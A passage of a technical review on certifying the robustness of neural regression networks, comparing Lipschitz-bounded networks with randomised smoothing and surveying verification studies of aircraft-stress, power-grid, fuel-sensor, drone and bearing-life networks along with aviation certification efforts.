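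1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). Its norm is 1.
2. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Its norm is also 1.

GroupSort only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector. Networks with GroupSort and suitable limits on their weights can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues note that the proof of this result uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2.

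ReLU also works if a layer adds its input back to its output. One such layer can compute the absolute value exactly, up to its sign, because x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|. Networks of these layers can also approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both results cover only functions with a single output, which is enough for many regression networks but not for classifiers, which need one score per category.

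### The price in regression

A network with a Lipschitz constant of L cannot fit a target whose slope is steeper than L. Suppose a network has one input, the sensor is accurate to ±0.15 and the output tolerance is 0.2. A certified radius of 0.15 requires L ≤ 0.2/0.15 ≈ 1.33. If the true value rises with a slope of 3 over a distance of 0.6, it changes by 1.8, but the prediction can change by at most 0.8. The error is therefore at least 0.5 at one end of that interval.

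A different kind of model wouldn't solve this problem. If the radius is at least 0.15 at every input, the output can change by at most 0.2 over each step of 0.15, and so by at most the same 0.8 over a distance of 0.6. A Lipschitz limit is stricter than the robustness requirement over shorter distances. The robustness requirement allows the output to rise by 0.2 within a distance of 0.01, but L = 1.33 allows a rise of only 0.013. The Lipschitz limit also applies in parts of the domain where the engineer may not need such a large radius.

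Changing the units of the output doesn't make the radius easier to prove, because the tolerance and L change by the same factor. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for classifiers, where dividing all scores by a constant divides the margin and L by that constant.

### How accuracy changes with the limit in classification

The choice of L can still affect a classifier through training, because the usual loss function rewards large differences between scores and a small L makes these harder to achieve. Chiron and colleagues trained versions of one network with different limits to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. These are all classification results:

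| Limit L | Accuracy | Correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 | Correct under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| None | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

With the strictest limit, L = 1, the network misclassifies so many images that it does worse than with L = 4 in every column. At L = 128, almost no image has a certificate at 0.14, yet about a third survive attacks more than three times that size, so the certificates there are probably much smaller than the true radii.

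*LiST* chooses L automatically by adjusting it until the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, which happened at about 35 in this test. An ordinary regression network has no confidence score, so L can't be chosen this way, but the engineer can calculate an upper limit for L by dividing the tolerance by the required radius.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. More training data also helps, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on the small photographs.

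### Penalising a small certified radius

Training can also encourage a larger radius without fixing L in advance. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) add to a classifier's loss a penalty that grows as the certified radius shrinks. They calculate the radius from the difference between two scores and an upper bound on that difference's Lipschitz constant. The penalty has the greatest effect on correctly classified images close to the decision boundary. In regression with one tolerance, every input has the same certified radius δ/L, so a penalty of this kind would be a penalty on L.

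A loose bound on L is a problem here because the penalty then flattens the network more than necessary. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore developed LipLT, a bound that is fast enough to recompute during training. For a ReLU network, it uses the fact that ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. Applied to g, this gives

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.25x₂ + ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ + 0.5x₂|.

The first term has a slope of 0.25, because the x₁ terms have already cancelled. For the other two terms, LipLT uses half the product of the layer norms, which is 1.26. The resulting bound is 1.51, compared with 2.52 for the full product and 1.41 for the exact constant. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the LipLT bound is never larger than the full product.

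### Averaging predictions over added noise

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. It adds Gaussian noise e with standard deviation σ to every input and averages the outputs:

f̄(x) = average of f(x + e).

Two nearby inputs have nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so the average output of f over those copies cannot differ much between them, however steep f is. Brau and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz constant. If the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹(f̄(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Suppose f̄(x₀) = 0.5, the tolerance is 0.2 and σ = 0.25. For the smoothed output to reach 0.7, Φ⁻¹(f̄(x)) must rise from 0 to 0.524, which requires moving the input a distance of at least 0.524 × 0.25 = 0.131. A fall to 0.3 requires at least the same distance, so 0.131 is a certified radius.

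This radius applies to the smoothed model f̄, not to the original network f. Suppose f has a narrow spike of height 5 that one in 10,000 noisy copies of the input hits. The spike adds only 0.0005 to the average, so it hardly affects the radius of f̄, but an input inside the spike moves the output of f far outside the tolerance. An engineer who certifies f̄ but runs f to save time therefore has no guarantee about the outputs of f.

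The smoothing noise σ is a design choice that affects how large a radius the smoothed model can guarantee. It need not match the sensor noise, which determines the required radius η. For example, a system with sensors accurate to ±0.01 can use σ = 0.25 if the averaged predictions are accurate enough.

### Certifying the probability of an acceptable output

*RS-Reg* certifies a probability instead of an average. For every input within the radius, one run of the network on a noisy copy must give an acceptable output with probability at least P. The calculation has four steps:

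1. Run the network on many noisy copies of x₀ and count the acceptable outputs.
2. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability of an acceptable output.
3. Moving the input by r shifts the whole noise distribution by r. In the worst case, this lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. Set this equal to P and solve for r, which gives r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.261. If P is also 0.99, the radius is zero, because any shift might lower the probability below P.

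Averaging several runs should help, but one extreme output can pull an ordinary average outside the tolerance. *RS-Reg* therefore assumes that the outputs have known limits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption by using a trimmed mean, which discards a share α of the outputs at each end and averages the rest.

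Suppose each run gives an acceptable output with probability 0.9, and the model uses 50 runs. With α = 0.2, it discards the ten highest and ten lowest outputs. The probability that at most ten outputs are unacceptable is 99%, and in that case trimming removes all of them. Without trimming, the worst-case guarantee requires all 50 outputs to be acceptable, which has a probability of 0.5%.

Trimming also increases the certified radius. In the example with p = 0.99 and P = 0.99, each run needs only about a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, so the radius rises from zero to about 0.261.

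Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on a system that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. They used 1,633 images from three outdoor scenes, with a tolerance of 1 or 5 metres. Most images received a certificate, and those that didn't often had poor lighting, an unusual angle or something blocking the view. The test estimated p from 100 noisy copies of each image, with 75% confidence, which is too low for a safety case.

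The certificates were for the ℓ2 norm. Each photograph contains about 1.2 million colour values, so converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by about 1,100.

### A radius from the variance and the gradient

*RS-Reg* and α-smoothing use only the share of acceptable outputs. To limit how far f̄ can move from its own value, Zhang and Frank start with the variance C of the network's outputs on noisy copies of x₀. The radius follows from a short calculation:

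1. The averages f̄(x₀) and f̄(x) weight the outputs of f by two noise distributions, one centred at x₀ and one at x. Let w be the ratio of the second density to the first at each point.
2. The difference f̄(x) − f̄(x₀) is then the average of (f − f̄(x₀))(w − 1) over the noise around x₀.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C times the standard deviation of w.
4. For Gaussian noise and a distance r between x₀ and x, the variance of w is exp(r²/σ²) − 1. The change in f̄ is therefore at most √C·√(exp(r²/σ²) − 1).
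5. Setting this equal to δ gives the certified radius σ√(ln(1 + δ²/C)).

With σ = 0.25, C = 0.04 and δ = 0.2, the ratio δ²/C is 1 and the radius is 0.25 × √(ln 2) ≈ 0.208. This is larger than the 0.131 calculated above from the output range alone.

The gradient of f̄ can raise the radius further. If its ℓ2 norm at x₀ is G, part of the variance, σ²G², comes from the linear trend, and only the rest can come from curvature. The change in f̄ is then at most

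√(C − σ²G²)·√(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + G·r.

The program finds the largest r for which this is at most δ. In the same example, the result depends on G as follows:

| Gradient norm G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0.268 |
| 0.2 | 0.242 |
| 0.67 | 0.208 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |

A larger gradient does not always mean a smaller radius. At G = 0.8, the linear trend accounts for all the variance, so f has no curvature and the radius is δ/G. Because Zhang and Frank have to estimate the gradient, they calculate a confidence interval for G and use the value in it that gives the smallest radius.

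For g at (1, 0) with σ = 0.1, nearly every noisy copy of the input stays in the wedge where g = 0.5x₂. The output variance is 0.0025, which alone certifies a radius of 0.168. The gradient norm of 0.5 accounts for almost all of this variance, and including the gradient norm in the calculation raises the certified radius to 0.4, the true value.

That result requires very accurate estimates. If the estimated variance is 1% too high, the certified radius falls from 0.4 to 0.237. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of the variance is about 1.4%, so an error of this size is normal. A local Lipschitz bound or a linear relaxation gives 0.4 for g without sampling.

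### Tests on rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank tested their method on a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels. The tolerance was 10°, and the network's average error was 4.53°. They certified 100 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. For each method, they chose the σ that gave the largest mean radius. In the table, "correct" means within 10° of the true angle. The first two methods also use the average output and the known range of angles.

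| Method | Best σ | Mean ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified at 0.15 | Correct and certified at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% | 1% |
| Variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% | 54% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% | 7% |

The method that uses the gradient gave a larger radius than α-smoothing for 94 of the 100 images, largely because it also works with strong noise. At σ = 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified no images because too few noisy outputs stayed within 10° of the original prediction.

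A radius of 0.21 is still small. It allows a single pixel to change by about a fifth of its range, or all 784 pixels to change by about 2 of 255 grey levels each.

To see how much larger the true radii might be, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed model at σ = 0.5. The attacks found violations for 82 images within the search limit, at distances that averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. For two of these images, the violation was inside the certified radius, which was 2.6 times too large in the worse case. Two errors in 100 are consistent with the 95% confidence level, but they show that a smoothing certificate can be wrong even when the program works as intended. The stated confidence is also approximate, because the confidence intervals rely on an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of samples grows.

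The certificate applies to the ordinary mean of the angles, but the attacks used the circular mean. For −175° and 175°, the ordinary mean is 0° and the circular mean is 180°. Comparing the certificate with the attacks is therefore less reliable for digits with angles near ±180°.

Predicting age from a photograph of a face avoids this problem. For a tolerance of 6 years, the mean certified radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 with the variance alone and 0.82 with α-smoothing. But all three results used σ = 0.75, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise this strong hides much of the face, and Zhang and Frank found that more noise made the age estimates less accurate. Even without noise, the average error was 6.73 years, more than the tolerance. Choosing σ only to maximise the radius therefore favours a model that ignores much of the image.

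### Choosing between a slope limit and smoothing

| | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, if L is a valid upper bound | Holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95% |
| Model certified | The network in use | The average over noisy inputs |
| Cost per prediction | One run | Many runs |
| Norm | Usually ℓ2 | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise |
| Accuracy lost | Where the target is steeper than L | Where the noise hides useful detail |
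| Training | Needs a special architecture or training method | Works with an existing model, but training with noise can help |

The difference in computing time matters most for systems that run continuously. Zhang and Frank needed 5 to 10 seconds per certificate on a data-centre graphics processor. Predictions take less time because they can use fewer noisy copies, but the average then varies from one calculation to the next. With C = 0.04 and 100 copies, its standard error is 0.02, a tenth of the tolerance in the example. The engineer has to set aside part of the tolerance for this variation. A Lipschitz-bounded network gives the same output every time, and its certified radius needs no further calculation.

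Smoothing has the advantage when retraining is impossible or the architecture has no useful Lipschitz bound, but it doesn't always work well on an existing model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares classifiers of small photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. With uniform noise, certified accuracy was 69.8% for a network trained on noisy images but only 10.2% for one trained normally, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The paper's method reaches 84.3% and is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. It replaces the network with a linear approximation near each input, so its certificates also depend on that approximation's accuracy.

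For a new regression system with a few sensors and a target that changes gradually, a Lipschitz-bounded network is usually the better choice. If the target is steeper than δ/η over distances longer than η, neither a Lipschitz-bounded network nor smoothing can provide both the required radius and accurate predictions. The engineer then needs more accurate sensors or a larger tolerance.

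## What studies of engineering networks found

Six studies published between 2020 and 2025 tested networks with numerical outputs for engines, aircraft, power grids and a drone. Only two of them computed a robustness radius. The others fixed the size of the input errors and checked how far the output could move. Five of the networks are small and fully connected:

| What the network predicts | Inputs | ReLU neurons | What the study computed |
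|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel injected into an engine (2020) | A time series and one other reading | 32 | Deviation |
| Voltages in a power grid (2023) | Readings from 3 sensors | 60 | Deviation and radius |
| Stress in aircraft parts (2024) | 216 | 330 | Whether the deviation is within the tolerance |
| Output of three power stations (2025) | 3 | Under 100 | Radius |
| Control signal for a gliding drone (2025) | 6 | 11 | Whether the deviation is within the tolerance |

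The sixth is a convolutional network that estimates how long an aircraft bearing will last.

### Aircraft stress with load errors of 5%

Maintenance programmes for aircraft structures are often based on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar flight history. Simulating the stress in each aircraft would allow individual schedules, but the simulations take too much computation for routine use. Airbus is therefore developing networks that approximate the simulations. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues tested early prototypes with 216 loads as inputs, two hidden layers of 165 neurons and 81 stresses as outputs.

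Each load can be wrong by up to 5% of its own value. The tolerance depends on the predicted stress, in normalised units:

- A stress between −10 and 10 may change by up to 1.
- Any other stress may change by up to 5% of its own value.

The requirement fails if any of the 81 outputs leaves its tolerance. In a norm that divides each error by the size of its input, the requirement is equivalent to a robustness radius of at least 0.05. The study does not compute the radius.

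The test had three stages. A gradient attack looked for violations, CROWN tried to prove the remaining points with a linear relaxation, and a mixed-integer solver handled whatever was left. The paper's overview of earlier work swaps the terms "complete" and "incomplete", but by the standard definitions CROWN is incomplete and the mixed-integer solver is complete. The table shows the results for 1,000 test points and two networks, which differ in the number of training epochs (passes through the training data):

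| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack finds a violation | 442 points | 448 points |
| CROWN proves the requirement | 554 points | 529 points |
| Solver proves the requirement | 4 points | 23 points |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Combining the stages made the test 16 times faster for the first network and 3.4 times faster for the second. The attack missed no violations, since the solver proved there were none at any of the points that reached it.

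For the network trained for 2 epochs, nearly all the saving came from the attack. Without CROWN, the test would have taken only slightly longer, 19.8 seconds instead of 16.6, because the solver starts by computing similar bounds itself. For the network trained longer, CROWN cut the time from 580 to 320 seconds, of which the last 23 points took 307, or about 13 seconds each. The longer training made the network harder to verify without making it more robust.

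### When a perfect model would fail

About 45% of the test points failed, but the networks may not be at fault, because even a perfect model can fail the requirement. Suppose a stress of 20 is the sum of 30 from one load and −10 from another. Errors of 5% in both loads can change the first contribution by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. If both changes have the same sign, the stress changes by 2, twice the tolerance of 1. When a stress above 10 is a weighted sum of the loads, the requirement can hold only if all the contributions have the same sign.

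The allowed change in predicted stress drops suddenly, from 1 at a stress of 10 to 0.505 at 10.1. Ducoffe and colleagues found that violations occurred mostly above 10 and almost never below it. They suggest investigating whether looser limits would be acceptable.

Some outputs were much easier to attack than others. In the follow-up slides *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) describes about 40% of the outputs as problematic. For five of these, Airbus trained separate networks with one output each, using a loss function that included certified bounds on the output. Attacks on these networks succeeded 5–10% less often than on the earlier models.

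### Radii for voltage estimates

Many local power grids have only a few sensors that measure voltage and current in real time, so operators have to estimate the voltage everywhere else. Azimian and colleagues verified neural networks that make these estimates for two grids. The first was a standard test grid with 34 nodes and three sensors. The second was a real grid in a US city, with one sensor and 642 nodes on one of its three phases. The sensors were accurate to 0.05%.

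They solved two mixed-integer problems for each voltage. One fixed the sensor error at 0.05% and found the largest possible error in the estimate. The other fixed the acceptable error in the estimate and found a radius, the smallest sensor error that could cause it. In both problems, the estimate's error was its difference from the true voltage, so the results cover the network's accuracy as well as its stability.

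In the first problem, the worst-case error was larger than the largest test error at every node of both grids. Testing alone would therefore have overstated the accuracy that can be guaranteed. Increasing the data set from 7,500 to 12,500 samples reduced the worst-case error, but each increase reduced it by less than the one before.

In the second problem, the tolerance for the test grid was a voltage error of 1%. The smallest radius was 0.82%, about 16 times the sensor error, and the solver found no violation at 10 of the 30 nodes listed. The tolerance for the real grid was stricter, at 0.2%, yet the smallest radius was 5.4%, and the solver found no violation at 527 nodes. The solver's limits on the neurons assume that every normalised input lies between 0 and 1, so the search does not reliably cover inputs outside that range, and finding no violation does not show that a node has an infinite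 radius.

The large radius for the real grid may also mean the network is too stable. If an input can change by 5.4% while the estimate stays within 0.2% of the same true voltage, the estimate hardly responds to the sensor.

### How batch normalisation made the grid problem smaller

Azimian and colleagues could use small networks because of batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer during training. After training, the rescaling is a fixed linear step, so it adds no binary variables to the mixed-integer problem. Two hidden layers of 30 neurons were enough for the test grid, while similar accuracy without batch normalisation required eight layers of 500. This reduced the number of binary variables from 4,000 to 60, before any simplification.

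They also solved the problems for different nodes and phases in parallel, and they fixed the state of any neuron that was always active or always inactive during training. Fixing neurons this way can invalidate the proof, because a neuron that is active for every training sample may still switch off somewhere in the perturbation ball, and the solver would then miss any violation that depends on that change. Interval bounds over the ball would show which neurons can safely be fixed.

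### Radii for power stations

The network in *LEVIS* sets the output of three power stations from the electricity demand at three places. Each station must stay within its physical limits, for example between 30 and 100 megawatts. These limits are the same for every reference input, so the radius shrinks as the network's output approaches one of them, as it does near a classifier's decision boundary. Across 52 balls with different centres, the radius ranged from 0.10 to 23.58, with a median of 0.42.

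At the grid's normal demand of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts, the exact radii and those from a Lipschitz bound were:

| Norm | Exact radius | Radius from the product of layer norms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 16.24 | 4.52 | 3.6 |
| ℓ1 | 47.28 | 4.80 | 9.9 |
| ℓ2 | 28.12 | 12.88 | 2.2 |

All three demand figures can therefore be wrong by up to 16 megawatts at once. The exact ℓ1 radius is almost three times the ℓ∞ radius, and the ℓ2 radius is almost √3 times the ℓ∞ radius. We would expect this pattern if the critical output depended almost entirely on total demand, with a violation once the total changes by about 48 megawatts.

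The Lipschitz bounds in this table look worse than necessary. The ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so an ℓ2 radius of 12.88 also certifies an ℓ1 radius of 12.88. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √3 gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of 7.44. If all three rows describe the same network, these conversions reduce the largest ratio from 9.9 to 3.7.

The published formula also divides the margin by √2, as formulas for classifiers do, but this is unnecessary when the limits are fixed. If the tests used that formula, removing the factor would raise every bound by 41%, and no ratio would be above 2.6. The bounds would still come from the product of layer norms, the loosest method in common use.

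*LEVIS* reports running times only for image classifiers. Finding a radius for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons took 1.34 seconds with the paper's faster method and 10.48 seconds with a mixed-integer solver that used CROWN bounds.

### Accuracy and guarantees in a fuel sensor

An engine controller needs to know how much fuel enters the engine, which a virtual sensor estimates from other measurements. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network for this task with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, small enough to run on the controller. Based on the noise they had observed, they allowed errors of 1% in each reading of a time series and 0.1% in a reading from a second sensor.

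Their robust training method computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the output for all allowed errors. If y is the true value, the squared error can't exceed the larger of (l − y)² and (u − y)². Training minimises this limit instead of the ordinary squared error. The table gives the mean relative error on 1,000 test points:

| Training | No noise | Random noise | Attack | Exact worst case | Fast upper bound |
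|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% |
| With random noise added | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Robust for large quantities only | 6.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 38.8% |

Robust training cut the worst-case error by almost two thirds but raised the error without noise by about 4 percentage points. If sensor errors are independent and uniformly distributed, as in the random-noise test, the ordinary network is more accurate than the robust one, and the network trained with added noise is the most accurate of the three. The robust network is better if errors can combine in harmful ways, or if the engine needs a guarantee that does not depend on a noise model.

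Accuracy mattered most for large injections, so Wong and colleagues also trained a network to be robust only for quantities above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that range, the network had an error of 3% without noise and a worst-case error of at most 10.69%, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the ordinary network. As a result of this training, the guarantee for small injections was weak, with a worst-case error of 107% for quantities below 0.2.

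The exact calculation took 15 to 20 minutes for each network, or about one second per test point. The fast bound was about 10% above the exact value for the ordinary network but only 2% above for the robust one, because robust training penalises a loose bound as well as a large error. These times are from 2020, so they are a poor guide to how long current verifiers would take.

### A drone controller too hard for the tools

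The smallest network, with 11 ReLU neurons, was one of the most difficult to verify. Kessler and colleagues studied it as the controller of a gliding drone modelled on a winged seed. Every half second, the controller reads six quantities, including the position and pitch angle, and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it close to a straight path.

Lipschitz training searched around each training point for the perturbed input with the highest ratio of output change to input change, and added the largest ratio to the loss. The table shows how often the requirement held around the training points. The tolerance is the L/ε that was verified, and all quantities are normalised.

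| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | Output tolerance | Ordinary training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timeout | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timeout | 13.6% |

The first two results for the ordinary network cannot describe the same set of points, because the percentage rises from 96.1% to 98.5% even though enlarging the ball at the same tolerance can never make the property easier to satisfy. Some runs probably timed out partway through and were still reported, since Kessler and colleagues left out a result only if a run finished fewer than 100 points. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore weak evidence. The clearest benefit of Lipschitz training is that the verifier could finish at a perturbation size of 0.01.

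Kessler and colleagues probably made the verification problem harder than necessary by giving the verifier two copies of the network to compare the outputs at the original and perturbed inputs. One copy would have been enough, because the original output is a constant for a fixed training point.

They also tried to prove that the controller always steers the drone back towards its path:

- For a drone above the path, Lipschitz training reduced the distance beyond which the verifier could prove a correct response from 46 to 30.
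- For a drone below the path, the distance stayed at 42. The horizontal positions in the training data span only about 41, so Kessler and colleagues consider guarantees this wide useless in practice.
- No network passed a test that required only gentle corrections close to the path.

Another tool simulated the controller and the drone's flight together for a range of starting heights. It proved that the controller with Lipschitz training would have the drone within 2 units of its path after 20 seconds, but the ordinary controller failed this test. The analysis fixed the other five starting values because allowing ranges for several of them made the computed set of possible positions grow uncontrollably. Even with this restriction, some runs took more than eight hours.

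### Bearing life and the aviation rules

Ground crews use the bearing network's estimates to plan maintenance. The network was the example in ForMuLA, a joint project of the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project showed in 2023 that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for certification.

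Aviation uses some of these words differently from machine learning. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguishes three properties:

- Stability is how the network responds to small perturbations around training points.
- Robustness is how it responds to inputs near the edge of the domain for which it was designed.
- Generalisation is how it responds to new inputs inside that domain.

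The robustness radius therefore measures what aviation engineers call stability.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the tests in more detail in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Besides stability, they checked monotonicity, which concerns sequences of readings in which a sign of wear changes steadily in one direction. They checked both properties around individual test points, first using guaranteed bounds on the output and then using simulations to search for violations. Some points can remain undecided after both steps.

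EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to scale to networks with many inputs. The robustness queries for the bearing-life networks in VNN-COMP 2026 let only a few inputs change, so the results do not show whether the tools scale to such networks.

ForMuLA is linked to EASA's guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ducoffe and colleagues note that this guidance lists local stability among the properties to check after training. EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a research project it launched in 2022 on approving machine learning. MLEAP covered model robustness, and EASA planned to use its final report in new rules for AI.

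EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and its US counterpart SAE International are also jointly writing an industry standard, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). A supplement with supporting information is planned for June 2027. Kirov (2026), in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects formal methods to play a large role in approving networks for use on aircraft.

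Such approval may come first for small networks. Cofer argued in 2023 that networks whose inputs are a few sensor readings of known range could meet even the strictest safety requirements, while networks that process images could not yet do so. The fuel sensor and the drone controller both use the simpler kind of input, although the drone study shows that proofs can be difficult even for a network with few inputs.

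### Network size, number of inputs and Lipschitz bounds

Network size alone does not explain which problems were difficult. The solver settled every point it received for the stress network, which has 330 ReLU neurons, while the verifier timed out on a drone controller with 11. Part of the difference comes from the tools and the encoding. The stress network also had few difficult points, since the attack and CROWN together settled at least 97.7% of all its points. Ducoffe and colleagues expect verification to take longer as their models become more robust, because attacks will settle fewer points, leaving more for the formal methods.

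Exact verification also worked when all 216 input loads could vary at once, although each varied by only 5% of its value. This is stronger evidence that exact methods can handle systems with many sensors than the competition results for bearing-life networks, but it comes from one application and a fully connected network. None of the studies shows that exact methods work for a large convolutional regression network with noise in every input.

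There is less evidence on Lipschitz bounds. Only *LEVIS* compares them with exact radii, using the product of layer norms on a network with three inputs. None of the six studies tested a local method such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local, so they don't show how loose the best current bounds would be on a trained engineering network.

A loose bound is good enough when there is plenty of spare margin. In the test grid of Azimian and colleagues, the smallest radius was 16 times the sensor error, so even a certificate ten times too small would have been enough. For the stress network, where the requirement fails at almost half the points, a loose bound could not distinguish the points that fail from those that pass narrowly. A better approach there is to start with an attack, follow it with linear relaxation, and use an exact solver for the few points that remain undecided.

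## What certificates at test points leave uncovered

A certificate computed at a test point covers only the ball of inputs around that point, and it usually applies to the network as evaluated in exact real arithmetic. In operation, most inputs lie outside these balls, and the computer running the network rounds its results. A system can therefore be unsafe even if every certificate is mathematically correct.

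### Bounding the error between samples

Testing gives the prediction error at sampled inputs where the true value is known. Two Lipschitz constants extend this to every other input. Let y(x) be the true value at x, with Lipschitz constant L_y, and let f be the network, with Lipschitz constant L_f. If the nearest sample xᵢ is at distance d from x, the error at x has three parts:

1. The true value changes between xᵢ and x by at most L_y·d.
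2. The error at the sample is |y(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|, which testing measures.
3. The prediction changes between xᵢ and x by at most L_f·d.

Adding them up gives

|y(x) − f(x)| ≤ |y(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + (L_y + L_f)·d.

*Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* (de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this bound and adds a term for measurement errors in the sampled values.

Near (1, 0), the example network g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the true function has a constant of 1 and the true value at (1, 0) is 0.05, so the error there is 0.05. At a distance of 0.05, the error is at most 0.05 + (0.5 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.125. A robustness certificate limits only the change in the prediction, which contributes 0.025 to this bound. The change in the true function contributes 0.05, which no analysis of the network can reduce.

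### The true function's constant is often an assumption

The steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower bound on L_y, and the size of the gap can't be determined from the samples alone. De Oliveira and colleagues sampled a system with three inputs at 527 points and found a steepest slope of 4.33. The system has a known formula, which gives a true constant of about 5.28, so the estimate from the samples was 18% too low.

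Measurement errors can instead make the estimate too large. If two samples are 0.001 apart and each measured value can be wrong by 0.01, the slope between them can be 20 too large.

The same experiment also shows why L_f matters. An ordinary network and a Lipschitz-bounded one both fitted the training samples to within 0.001, but on 10,000 new points the largest error was 2.95 for the ordinary network and 0.34 for the bounded one. The bounded network's guarantee is much weaker than its measured error. With its certified constant of 5.37, the error bound is about 5.3 at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest training sample, which is a typical distance for this many samples.

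An engineer may be able to derive L_y from the physics of the system, or assume that the true function follows a statistical model. The problem is easier when a network replaces known equations. *Certified Neural Approximations* (2025) bounds the error between a network and a known dynamical system by verifying simple approximations and splitting the domain where necessary. The bound does not cover any difference between the equations and the real system. If the real response can jump, for example when a part buckles, no finite L_y exists.

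### The cost of covering a domain

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a box with sides of 0.1, so covering an n-dimensional unit cube takes 10ⁿ balls. A network with two inputs needs 100 balls, and one with five needs 100,000. The aircraft-stress network, with 216 inputs, would need 10²¹⁶. Halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by 2ⁿ.

These figures assume a regular grid. Random samples leave larger gaps. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that for N uniform random samples and n inputs, the distance term shrinks in proportion to (log N / N)^(1/n). With five inputs, halving that term takes more than 32 times as many samples.

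Covering the domain with certified balls of radius 0.05 doesn't guarantee every input a robustness radius of 0.05, because a perturbation can push an input near the edge of a ball out of it. An input does have a radius of at least η at tolerance δ if it lies within h of a test point whose certified radius is at least h + η at tolerance δ/2. The input and its perturbed version then both lie in that test point's ball, so their outputs are each within δ/2 of the output at the centre and within δ of each other. With h = η = 0.05, this condition requires a certified radius of 0.1 at tolerance δ/2 for every test point.

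A global Lipschitz constant L certifies a radius of δ/L at every input, including those outside the test set. A fast certifier can also check each new input as it arrives. But neither approach shows whether the prediction at a new input is accurate. That requires samples of the true function and a bound on how fast it changes.

Some systems have finitely many possible inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes checking a network at every discretised input against a table of correct outputs. This covers all of those inputs, but the table grows just as quickly with the number of dimensions.

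### Bounds from irregular samples

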